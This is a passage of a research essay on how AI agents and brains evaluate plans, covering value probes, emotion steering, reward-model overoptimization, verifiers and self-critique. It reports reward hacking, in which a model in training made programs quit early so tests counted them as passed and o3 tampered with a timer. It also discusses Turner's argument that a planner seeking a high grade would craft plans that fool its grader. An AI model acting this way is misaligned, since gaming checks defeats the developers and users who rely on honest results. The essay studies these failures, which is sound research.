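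Some researchers have gone back to learned critics. *TPPO* (2026) uses one to train models to reason and checks its estimates against sampled endings at fixed points through each answer. This tests whether the critic's estimates change correctly when an answer improves or goes wrong between two points, an ability that explained variance can fail to measure. It doesn't test whether the critic credits every token correctly.

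A developer can replace a critic when it's possible to return to any point in a task, try again and easily check the result. Mathematics problems with known answers allow this. To return to the middle of an answer, the developer feeds the text so far back into the model. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe training against automatic checkers as a success mainly in mathematics and logic, where a program can confirm the answer. An agent negotiating a contract can't go back to an earlier email and try again, and it may take months to find out whether the contract was a good one.

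Even when an agent can try out its options, doing so can take too much computation. AlphaGo could have scored each position by having its strongest policy network play the game out from there many times. Its value network was nearly as accurate and needed 15,000 times less computation.

### Removing a language model's estimate of its own success

Deleting the critic of a trained language model would not change the model's behavior, but the model itself may contain an estimate of how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such an estimate and then disabled it.

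As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. Xu and colleagues trained a small network, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then ranked the positions in the list by how heavily the probe relied on them. The top 1% predicted success about as well as the full list. They call these positions "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to value, but stress that the name doesn't imply a biological match.

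Next, the researchers zeroed the top 1% of coordinates (about 36 of 3,584) in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The undamaged model solved 75.2% of them. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen at random, those that a similar probe used to predict the next token, and those that a method called Wanda selects for their large weights and activations.

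| Layer | "Value neurons" removed | Random | Next-token coordinates | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Removing the coordinates from layer 2 lowered the model's accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Accuracy changed little on two tests of factual recall (42.6% to 46.2% and 27.2% to 24.2%). However, Xu and colleagues ran the recall tests only for layer 2, where removal did the least harm. After removal at layer 5, the model solved almost no problems, and it may also have lost the ability to recall facts or even to write sensibly.

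They describe their results as preliminary, mainly for two reasons. A probe trained on different answers might select different coordinates. The selected coordinates also overlap with those that carry unusually large numbers, and deleting a large number may disrupt the model regardless of what that number represents. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) adds to this second concern. It reports that small language models recreated such large numbers even inside a separate channel reserved for their answers, and interprets this as evidence that the numbers are useful.

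Xu and colleagues also tried removing four other sets of components associated with extreme values in layer 2. The most harmful removal lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8%, a much smaller drop than the one to 37.0%. Extreme values alone therefore don't seem to explain the result in that layer. They are a more plausible explanation in layer 3, where removing the components selected using Wanda lowered accuracy by 27 points.

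Deleting what a probe uses may also leave the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this for a related method, which removes a single direction from the hidden state. A new probe could still find the information elsewhere, so the resulting loss of accuracy did not show whether the model needed it. Xu and colleagues remove many coordinates rather than one direction, but fitting a new probe would help there too. If it could still predict success from the remaining 99%, the model would not have lost its estimate, and its mathematics must have failed for another reason.

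### Was it evaluation or reasoning?

If the information really was gone, the model might be unable to tell good steps from bad ones, or it might be worse at every step. The recall tests can't distinguish these, because small faults compound over long answers, so a small, general fault would look like a specific loss of reasoning. If a solution takes 20 steps and the damage makes each one 3.5% less likely to be right, accuracy falls by about half (0.965²⁰ = 0.49), which is roughly the drop from 75.2% to 37.0%. Accuracy on factual questions that take one step would fall only from 42.6% to about 41%.

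The coordinates may also represent something other than value. Before a model starts to answer, its chance of success depends largely on how hard the question is. In the comparisons by Xu and colleagues, the length of the question predicted success almost as well as the value neurons did, with an average score of 0.62 against 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If some of the coordinates encode the kind of problem, removing them would harm the model's plans before there was anything to evaluate.

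Researchers could test whether the damaged model can still generate solutions by having it write many answers to each problem and using a reliable checker to choose among them. If correct answers were still common, the model would have lost only the ability to pick them, but if there were almost none, generation would have failed too. Researchers could also ask the damaged model to judge solutions written by an undamaged one. Xu and colleagues measured only how often the damaged model was right.

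Xu and colleagues have better evidence that hidden states contain usable evaluations. They trained a second probe to detect whether a paragraph had raised or lowered the chance of success, the same kind of error that a critic computes. Three language models then wrote four candidates for each paragraph of a solution, and the probe picked one. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. The probe could therefore rank alternative next steps to some extent, which the PPO critics could not. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the layer where the probe worked best. The result also shows only that an outside program can use the information, and the model may not use it in the same way.

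None of this requires a developer to have built in a critic. Xu and colleagues ran the first probe on a model before and after reinforcement learning, and about 16 of the top 36 coordinates were the same, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not report its results.

### Emotion-related representations

Damasio thought that feelings mark options as good or bad, so another way to look for evaluation in a language model is to alter its representations of emotion and see whether its choices change. Researchers do this by steering, or adding a pattern of numbers associated with an emotion to the model's hidden state as it runs. The method doesn't require the model to feel anything.

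*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this with strategic games set in everyday situations, some with several rounds or agents. Inducing an emotion changed what the models chose, but often not in the way it would change a person's choice. Some models responded weakly, and others shifted in the opposite direction. Emotion-related representations can therefore influence decisions, but they don't reliably play the role Damasio proposed for somatic markers.

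Other experiments measured how steering changed a model's internal signals or its text, rather than its choices. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models and found that each emotion's internal signal rose as intended, by as little as 16 units in one model and by more than 7,500 in another. The difference mostly reflects how each model's numbers are spread out, so it doesn't show which model an emotion affects more. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which way a model had been steered all agreed that its text had become more joyful or more angry. But steering toward anger also reduced the text to garbled swearing. If a model steered that hard made a bad decision, the cause might be general breakdown rather than a change in what it valued.

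Steering can also change how readily a model acts on an evaluation without changing how well it evaluates. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering shifts the criterion a model uses to assess hazards in images. Suppose a model scores scenes for danger from 0 to 10 and warns about anything above 6. If steering toward fear lowers the threshold to 4, the model will warn about more real hazards and more harmless scenes, though its scores haven't changed. If the steering instead made the scores noisier, the model would miss more hazards for any given number of false alarms. An experimenter can't tell these two effects apart by counting warnings, and has to test both dangerous and harmless scenes and record the mistakes on each.

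## What happens when a separate reward model or verifier judges an AI agent's plans?

Developers often use a separate reward model or verifier to judge an AI agent's plans. They can then train the agent to produce higher-scoring outputs. Or they can leave the agent unchanged, have it make *n* attempts at a task and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-*n* selection.

A bad judge can do more harm when it is used to train the agent than when it only selects among the agent's attempts. At worst, selection returns the worst attempt, which the agent could have produced anyway. Training changes what the agent produces, and can lead it to outputs it would almost never have tried before.

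### Pushing a score too far

In theory, picking the highest of many scores favours plans that the evaluator overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the size of this effect in real reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, used those to select answers or to train the model that wrote them, and then scored the resulting answers with the large reward model.

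To measure how hard they had pushed, they used the KL divergence between the original language model and the result. For best-of-*n* selection this depends only on *n*:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

It is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed one of two curves:

selection: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

training: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

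Here *α* reflects how useful the score is at first, and *β* reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The next table applies the selection curve to two reward models, using invented values. Both have *α* = 1, but *β* is 0.2 for the better one and 0.35 for the worse one.

| Answers compared | *d* | Gain with the better reward model | Gain with the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
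| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.34 |

With the worse reward model, quality peaks at about 20 answers, and by 60,000 the chosen answer is worse than one picked at random. With the better model, quality peaks at about 1,400 answers and then declines slowly. In both cases, the score that the developer can see keeps rising even after quality starts to fall.

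Gao and his colleagues found that larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before quality fell. A penalty for moving away from the original language model did not help much. It slowed training, but at any given distance from the original model, the true quality was about the same as without the penalty, so stopping early would have worked as well. Because the "true" quality in these experiments was itself a model's score, the curves show how a small model's judgement diverges from a large one's. People's judgements might diverge from a reward model's sooner or later than that.

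More recent evidence about training mostly concerns agents that cheat on tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model in training on programming tasks learned to make its programs quit early in a way the tests counted as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported similar behaviour in a finished model, OpenAI's o3, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On a set of machine-learning research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs. In one, it was asked to speed up a program and tampered with the timer instead. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs. METR suggested that o3 cheated more often on the research tasks because it could see the scoring code.

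Srivastava and Aggarwal still list such exploitation among the persistent problems of training language models this way. But training on a judge's score can also help. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, trained a robot controller to pick up a ketchup bottle, adding a language model's rating of its progress to the ordinary reward for success. With the ratings, the controller learned about 1.8 times as fast and reached a final success rate of 76%, compared with 69% without them. Keeping the reward for actual success limits what an agent can gain by fooling the judge.

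### Producing a right answer and picking it out

When an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and a judge chooses one, the agent can fail because no attempt was right or because the judge passed over a right one. Researchers can separate these causes by comparing three success rates on the same attempts: the average for a single attempt, the share of tasks with at least one right attempt, and the share on which the chosen attempt is right. A judge that picks at random will only match the single-attempt average, while a perfect judge will succeed on every task that has at least one right attempt.

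Kwok and colleagues report all three for two tests of coding agents. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 long command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real faults in software projects. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, and three different models each made one attempt at each SWE-Bench task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, judged the attempts on both tests. The last three rows below can be calculated from the others.

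| | Terminal-Bench V2 | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt right, on average | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Chosen attempt right | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| At least one attempt right | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Share of the possible gain that the judge achieved | 38% | 25% |
| Tasks with no right attempt | 7.9% | 15.6% |
| Tasks with a right attempt that the judge passed over | 5.6% | 6.2% |

Selection recovered well under half of what a perfect judge would have recovered. But on both tests, the agents failed more often because no attempt was right than because the judge chose badly, so they only loosely fit the description of a good planner with a bad evaluator. More attempts would change this balance. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of every agent on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard, 98.9% of the tasks had at least one right answer, so almost every remaining failure would have come from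 choosing badly.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. The gain of 3.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench V2 amounts to three tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, always picking the attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three models, would have scored 76.8%. The judge that read the attempts scored only 1.4 points higher, a difference of seven tasks.

A high rate for any of *n* can also overstate the agent's ability when lucky guesses count. Someone who guesses at random five times on a question with four possible answers will be right at least once 76% of the time. Lucky guesses are much rarer when the answer is a working program.

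### Getting more out of a judge

When a language model marks answers, the usual method is to take the mark it is most likely to give. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible marks, weighted by how likely the model is to give each. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of giving one answer 5 out of 5 and a 40% chance of giving it 4. For another answer, the chances are 90% and 10%. The usual method gives both answers a 5, but the averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

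In one real example, an agent had to rewrite a slow database query. In one attempt, it checked the new query against the results of the original, while in the other it tested the query only on a new database it had made up. Over 100 repetitions, the usual method, which rounds to one of five marks, ranked the better attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Breaking those ties with a coin would make it right about 56 times. Averaging over the same five marks was right 69 times, and averaging over 20 marks was right 77 times. The model had useful information about which attempt was better, but rounding the marks hid some of it.

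Repeating the evaluation helped less. On pairs of right and wrong attempts at Terminal-Bench V2 tasks, the averaged marks from one evaluation put the right attempt first 74.7% of the time. Averaging 16 evaluations of each pair raised this only to 77.5%. If the errors were independent and all pairs were equally hard, 16 evaluations should have raised it above 99%. So either most of the errors must recur across evaluations, or the model can't distinguish the two attempts in many of the pairs. Asking separately about the requirements, the final output and signs of errors raised the figure to 78.3%.

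Kwok and colleagues also suggest showing users the judge's score while an agent works, as a sign of progress. The correlation between the number of steps taken and the score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones, so the score usually rose in both. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a run will succeed, although the score's level may still be informative.

### A formal checker, a second model or the agent itself

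For some planning problems, a program can check a plan perfectly. In Blocksworld, for example, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they match a given arrangement. Each action has preconditions (the hand can't pick up a block with another on top), and a program called VAL steps through the plan to check whether every action is allowed and the goal is reached.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) compared VAL with a language model's criticism of its own plans. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan and then judged it. If it judged the plan wrong, it was given the failed plan and the criticism and tried again, up to ten times. In a comparison condition, VAL decided whether each plan was correct. One of the planning tests, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the usual names of actions and objects with misleading words.

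| Problem | No critique | Own critique | Formal checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Parcel deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Parcel deliveries, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Rooms and keys, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much the model lost by judging its own plans imperfectly. The gap between the last column and 100% shows how often it couldn't find a plan in the allowed attempts, even with a perfect judge. On the harder deliveries, the model lost 6 percentage points to imperfect self-judgement and 61 because it failed to find a plan.

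These results were much better than earlier ones. Bohnet and colleagues quote work by Stechly and colleagues in which GPT-4's critique of its own plans raised its success on Blocksworld from 40% to only 55%, while a formal checker raised it to 87%. On the disguised version, GPT-4's own critique lowered success from 4% to zero. Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, which are now old, but their tests of different instructions show what made the critique work. The model solved about 56% of a set of Blocksworld problems without any critique, and 57.5% when asked simply to reason about whether the plan was right. It solved 79.5% when given the rules and told to check each action's preconditions and write down the resulting state.

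So the useful part of the critique was predicting what the plan would do, which is part of plan generation. Once the model has predicted the final arrangement, comparing it with the goal is easy. Success at self-critique here is little evidence about whether a model can judge which of two workable plans is better.

Most of the remaining errors were bad plans that the model accepted. These matter more than rejections of good plans, because accepting a plan ends the search, whereas after a rejection the agent can try again. Suppose a critic accepts every good plan and one bad plan in ten, and the agent keeps trying until a plan is accepted. If half the agent's plans are good, as they might be on easy problems, the accepted plan will be good 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91% of the time. If only a tenth are good, as on harder problems, the figure falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 53%. Having Gemini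 judge each plan five times and take the majority view raised its success with 3–5 blocks from 85.5% to 89.3%.

No formal checker exists for most everyday plans, so developers often use a second language model to judge them. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested four language models as judges of household plans. The plans came from recordings of people operating a simulated helper, and annotators had marked the people's mistakes, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. In a single reading, o4-mini found 80% of the mistakes, and 93% of the steps it objected to were real mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 found only 68% but raised no false alarms. For every 100 mistakes, o4-mini caught 12 more than DeepSeek-R1 but raised about six false alarms. Which judge is better depends on how much harm comes from missing a mistake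 or deleting a necessary step, which can't be determined from the plan alone.

The judges tended to miss problems that depended on steps far apart in the plan, such as picking up an object long before using it. When a judge and a planner took turns, the judge had no objections left within three rounds for 96.5% of plans. Some of those plans may still have contained mistakes, because a judge also stops objecting when it can't detect the mistakes that remain.

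Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, describe a similar weakness in plans that pass files between software tools. In their example, every step reads well, but the plan sends a poster to the tool meant for a chart and the chart to the tool meant for the poster. Their verifier represents the plan as a network of steps and connections, and learns from correct plans that the researchers damaged by swapping a tool or removing a step. It improved the final plans more than the best alternative did, with relative gains of 2% on a measure of individual steps, 9% on connections and 16% on whole plans. This pattern fits their explanation that language-model judges miss faults in how steps connect, though a verifier trained on two kinds of artificial damage may miss other kinds.

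A perfect checker can also supply the reward in training. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on ten kinds of planning problem. One version learned to imitate plans written by a conventional planning program. Another started with the same training and then learned from VAL's verdicts. On new problems of the same ten kinds, the first version produced valid plans 82.9% of the time and the second 78.1%. Neither produced any valid plans on two kinds of problem left out of training.

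The failed plans there mostly used legal actions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Training with a perfect judge had evidently not taught the model to judge progress on unfamiliar problems. The researchers tested only one small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and took only one plan per problem, so we don't know whether VAL could have found a good plan among many attempts.

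### Why similar reward models generalise differently

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons, start from the same language model and still behave very differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two common designs. An explicit reward model reads the language model's hidden state at the end of an answer and turns it into a score. An implicit one has no separate output. Its score is

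*r* = *β* ln(*p* / *p*₀),

where *p* is the probability that the language model gives to the answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before training, and *β* is a constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely.

In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They almost always ranked the answer that disagreed higher.

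An implicit reward model learns about particular words. When training makes "yes" more likely at some point in an answer, it makes other words less likely there, including words that mean the same thing. An explicit reward model scores answers using the hidden state, which is similar for answers with similar meanings.

Implicit models did as well as explicit ones, or better, when the test moved to a different subject, such as from general conversation to mathematics or code. Explicit models also lost some accuracy on paraphrases in the larger experiments. Neither design is more robust in all cases, and a developer who tested only on new subjects would miss the problem with paraphrases.

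Razin and colleagues also tested another explanation, that an implicit reward model judges badly where producing a right answer is harder than recognising one, because the model is also a generator. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, the implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but they couldn't produce a single correct route.

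The formula explains how the same parameters can judge routes almost perfectly yet almost never produce a correct one. Suppose a correct route has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing before training, and training makes it seven times as likely without making incorrect routes any more likely. The model now scores correct routes clearly higher than incorrect ones, but it still produces a correct route only about once in 140 million attempts.

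### Judging research before and after the results

Judging is much harder when nobody can check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

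With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 matches, compared with about 46 from guessing, and the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 also scored highest of many models, so some of its lead over chance may be luck. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human standard is not very reliable either. The researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs before they discussed the proposals and before Baig and colleagues removed the close calls. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used little reasoning and no web search. Effort may well matter, since Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 went from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

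*TasteVal* (2026), an evaluation by Jaffe and Sherburn, seems to support the opposite conclusion. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a person or a model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out. Each person or model had 40 hours on one powerful processor and 120 hours in total. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight or very large.

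Both results can be true because the second test lets experiments correct a bad judgement. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, one of them excellent, but can't tell which. If each takes four hours to test, the researcher can find the excellent one within 40 hours by testing them all, but would pick it only a tenth of the time if forced to choose one in advance. Opus 5.5 can't have been choosing blindly, because its score depended on how quickly it made progress, but it could read each result before deciding what to try next. A model in the proposal test gets no results. The tests also use different standards. The second measures progress on a task, while the proposal test measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which proposal would work.

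An experiment that falls between these two gives some support to this explanation. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and predicted their outcomes. The researchers compared these predictions with the outcome of every proposal. The four larger models proposed worthwhile experiments about three times in five, but they were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

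Current models may produce weaker ideas, as well as failing to recognize their good ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with work that human researchers later published. The models took up the same problems and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models thought the models' proposals fell furthest behind in their chance of success. That could be a fault in generation, but it could also come from poor judgment, because a model that judges badly while it is writing will write down worse ideas.

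### Stating the best action and not taking it

In all these tests, a program acts on the judge's verdict by keeping the best-scoring attempt, or an agent does so by revising the rejected plan. A language model working alone has to act on its own judgement, and sometimes it doesn't. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a model repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts.

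To do well, a player has to try machines it knows little about. The researchers told the model to use a standard rule, which adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far. The bonus is larger for machines the player has tried less. If machine A has averaged 5 points over 20 tries and machine B has averaged 4 over two tries, the bonuses might be 0.9 and 2.8. The totals are then 5.9 for A and 6.8 for B, so the player should try B.

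Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion parameters, worked out the rule correctly in 87% of its written reasoning. But when its reasoning was correct, it took the action the rule favoured only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the action with the best average so far, which in the example would be machine A. Schmied and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning narrowed the gap and made the model explore more.

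The researchers had supplied the rule, so the 87% shows that the model could calculate a value someone else had defined, not that it would have valued exploration by itself. The failure comes after that calculation, when the score the model has just written down doesn't determine what it does. In this game, a developer could fix the problem with a short program that reads the model's figures and picks the option with the highest one. That wouldn't work for o3's cheating, which shows a similar gap in a more capable model. When METR asked o3 about the kind of cheating it had done, o3 disavowed it as contrary to what users want, but it had given no score that a program could have acted on.

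## How far does the comparison between patients and AI agents hold?

A language model that works out the best action and then takes another resembles EVR, who could list workable options and still not know what to do. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, drew a broader comparison in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a man whose brain damage had taken away his emotions. The man spoke well and passed his tests, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotion might be "some kind of a value function thing".

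Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model with a value function could learn from a proof attempt as soon as the function rated it hopeless, whereas most reasoning models of the time learned only from a grade on the final answer. Sutskever thought evolution may have built emotions into the human value function. He also thought emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, though he admitted that hunger guides people badly when food is plentiful.

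Later in the interview he conceded that anything a developer can do with a value function is also possible without one, "just more slowly". He thought a more basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people.

The concession is reasonable for training, since methods such as GRPO often work well without a critic. But "more slowly" can mean far more slowly. Suppose a task consists of ten decisions with three options each, which makes 59,049 possible sequences. An agent that can recognise the best position after every two decisions only has to try nine short sequences at each of five stages, or 45 in all. An agent without that ability may have to try all 59,049 full sequences, about 1,300 times as many. If each attempt takes a month in the real world, that would take about 4,900 years.

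The concession also holds only if something still scores the final outcome. A chess player with no value function still knows that checkmate wins. Without that knowledge, extra time wouldn't help him.

Sutskever's examples of value functions are about learning, but EVR, the patient he discusses, had trouble making choices. EVR had already been learning for 35 years when he fell ill. If his emotions had only helped him learn, as a critic does in training, he should have kept choosing restaurants as before, at least for a while. His case is therefore more relevant to agents that consult an evaluator when they make a choice than to agents that use one only in training.

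### The patient behind the story

Sutskever didn't name the man and wasn't sure whether the cause was a stroke or an accident. The story closely matches EVR's, although EVR had a tumour. Sutskever may have misremembered the detail about the socks. In the 1985 description that Linquist and Bartol quote, EVR took about two hours to get ready for work, and some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair.

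Other differences matter more. Patients like EVR have not lost all emotion. Damasio wrote in 1996 that their ability to express emotion and experience feelings was "compromised". Their skin responses to emotional pictures were abnormal when they looked in silence but normal when they described the pictures aloud. Nor was EVR bad at every decision, as he answered moral dilemmas in the clinic without hesitating. Damasio also listed trouble planning the working day and the more distant future among these patients' symptoms, so even by his account they had not lost only evaluation.

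EVR's doctors also noticed, as Linquist and Bartol point out, that nothing seemed to get him to wash, eat or go to work when he woke up. They suggest that he may have chosen a restaurant, been unable to make himself go in, and started again with the next one. If so, he had the values but lacked the drive to act on them. That is possible, but he also compared brands, prices and payment methods at length before buying small items, which looks more like trouble reaching a preference.

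Commentators on the interview raised a different objection, that emotions carry more information than a single score. A man who feels uneasy in a dark street learns that the street may be a bad choice and starts looking for whatever made him uneasy. Losing that feeling would affect what he notices and predicts as well as how he rates his options.

Edge's *Caring Machines* draws a stronger conclusion from the same patient, that making a decision requires emotion because it requires wanting one outcome more than another. AlphaGo is a counterexample, unless "emotion" means any ranking at all. It ranks moves and plays the one it ranks highest, and its designers didn't have to give it feelings to do this. The lesion cases can show at most that people get some of their rankings from emotion.

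### A brain with a separate judge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more detailed model of how a brain might divide the work. He presents it as his own view and not as the consensus of neuroscientists. It works like this:

1. A "thought generator", roughly the cortex, produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym".
2. Hundreds or thousands of "thought assessors" predict what will follow from it. One might predict pain, another a sweet taste, and another how good the thought will turn out to be overall.
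3. A "steering subsystem", made of inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, combines these predictions with the state of the body and gives an overall verdict.
4. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and can control behaviour. If it is bad, the generator drops the thought and produces another, such as "I'll go to the café instead".

In this model, people consider plans largely one at a time, because each thought occupies much of the cortex. The steering subsystem can also overrule the assessors. For example, an animal that has learned to expect something nasty from very salty water can suddenly find it attractive when its body is short of salt. Patients with vmPFC damage who keep choosing a food they have had enough of seem to lack this kind of adjustment.

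Byrnes argues that the generator and the assessors have to learn separately. The generator learns to find thoughts that get good verdicts. If the same learning process could also change the assessors, the easiest way to improve the verdicts would be to make the assessors give every thought a good one. The person would then feel that all his plans were excellent and have no reason to look for better ones. So the assessors need their own training signal, based on what happens afterwards.

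Byrnes's argument is a good one for training planning and judging with separate signals, but it doesn't show that they need separate machinery. KataGo does both with one network. It avoids inflating its own scores because it is trained to match its scores to the results of games and its suggestions to the moves its search prefers. If brains share machinery in this way, one lesion could impair both abilities, as the results from Four-in-a-Row suggest. A learner that used one signal for both, performed well and didn't inflate its own scores would be evidence against Byrnes's argument.

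In his model, a faulty evaluator would also have different effects. Shifting every score by the same amount is harmless when an agent compares its options side by side, but it matters when the agent keeps or drops one thought at a time. Suppose the man choosing a restaurant goes to the first one that scores above 5. With true scores of 8, 6 and 3, he rejects the pizzeria and accepts either of the others. If every score rises by 10, he goes to whichever restaurant he thinks of first, even the pizzeria. If every score falls by 10, he rejects all three and stays at home.

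Byrnes, who says he is no expert on either condition, compares evaluation that always comes out good to mania and evaluation that always comes out bad to depression. EVR's hours of indecision and his reckless investment could likewise reflect an evaluator that rated everything too low at some times and too high at others. This is a guess, since nobody tested EVR for it.

Byrnes's model fits the lesion evidence awkwardly in one respect, because it places the learned estimate of overall value in the striatum and the thought generator in the cortex. The vmPFC is part of the cortex, so on a literal reading its loss would damage the generator. Byrnes warns that his anatomical labels are simplified, but anyone who uses these patients as examples of a brain without its evaluator still needs to explain where in the brain the evaluator was.

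### An agent that aims at the score

Byrnes explains why an evaluator should learn separately from a planner. Alex Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, in *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022, with Garrett Baker), argued that keeping them separate can be dangerous if the planner's aim is to get a high score. His example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. One part proposes plans, and another grades them by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce. The argument has four premises:

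1. The planner wants the highest grade, and cares about diamonds only as far as they affect it.
2. Among all possible plans, some would fool the grader into giving a higher grade than any honest plan could get.
3. A capable enough planner can find such a plan.
4. Nobody can build a grader that judges every possible plan correctly.

If all four are true, the planner will choose a plan that fools the grader. Turner estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train a grader secure against an equally intelligent planner.

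He compares two children. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants his mother to judge that he is doing so. At first they act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realising it she thinks better of plans that involve him. As the second child comes to understand her, he spends less time working and more time near the gym teacher, which the first child has no reason to do.

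Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide its thinking as it goes along. Suppose the first child's friends are talking about a video game before a mathematics lesson. He expects to daydream in class if he stays, which bothers him because he wants to work hard. He makes an excuse and leaves, without having listed every possible plan and looked for the highest grade. In the discussion under the essay, Turner said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work is coming up with them.

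Byrnes replied that this only hides the conflict. If a developer gives an AI a direct desire for diamonds but its idea of a diamond is slightly wrong, it may fill warehouses with something else. The AI would regard this as a success, while the developer would see the kind of exploit that Turner feared. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He objects to agents whose main aim is a high grade, not to every agent that grades its plans. His objection therefore doesn't apply to Byrnes's assessors, as long as the person wants the things the assessors predict and not merely their approval.

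Another critic argued that an AI that doesn't search for the best-scoring plan will lose to one that does. Turner answered that searching all possible plans wastes effort, because the agent must then defend its own judgement against the misleading plans it finds. But considering only a few plans is safe only if the process that produces them is reliable, and stored values already influence which plans come to a person's mind. The critic also noted that people fall for cults and crazy ideologies, including some they invent themselves. Turner thought that most of these cases involve someone else trying to persuade the victim, though he accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

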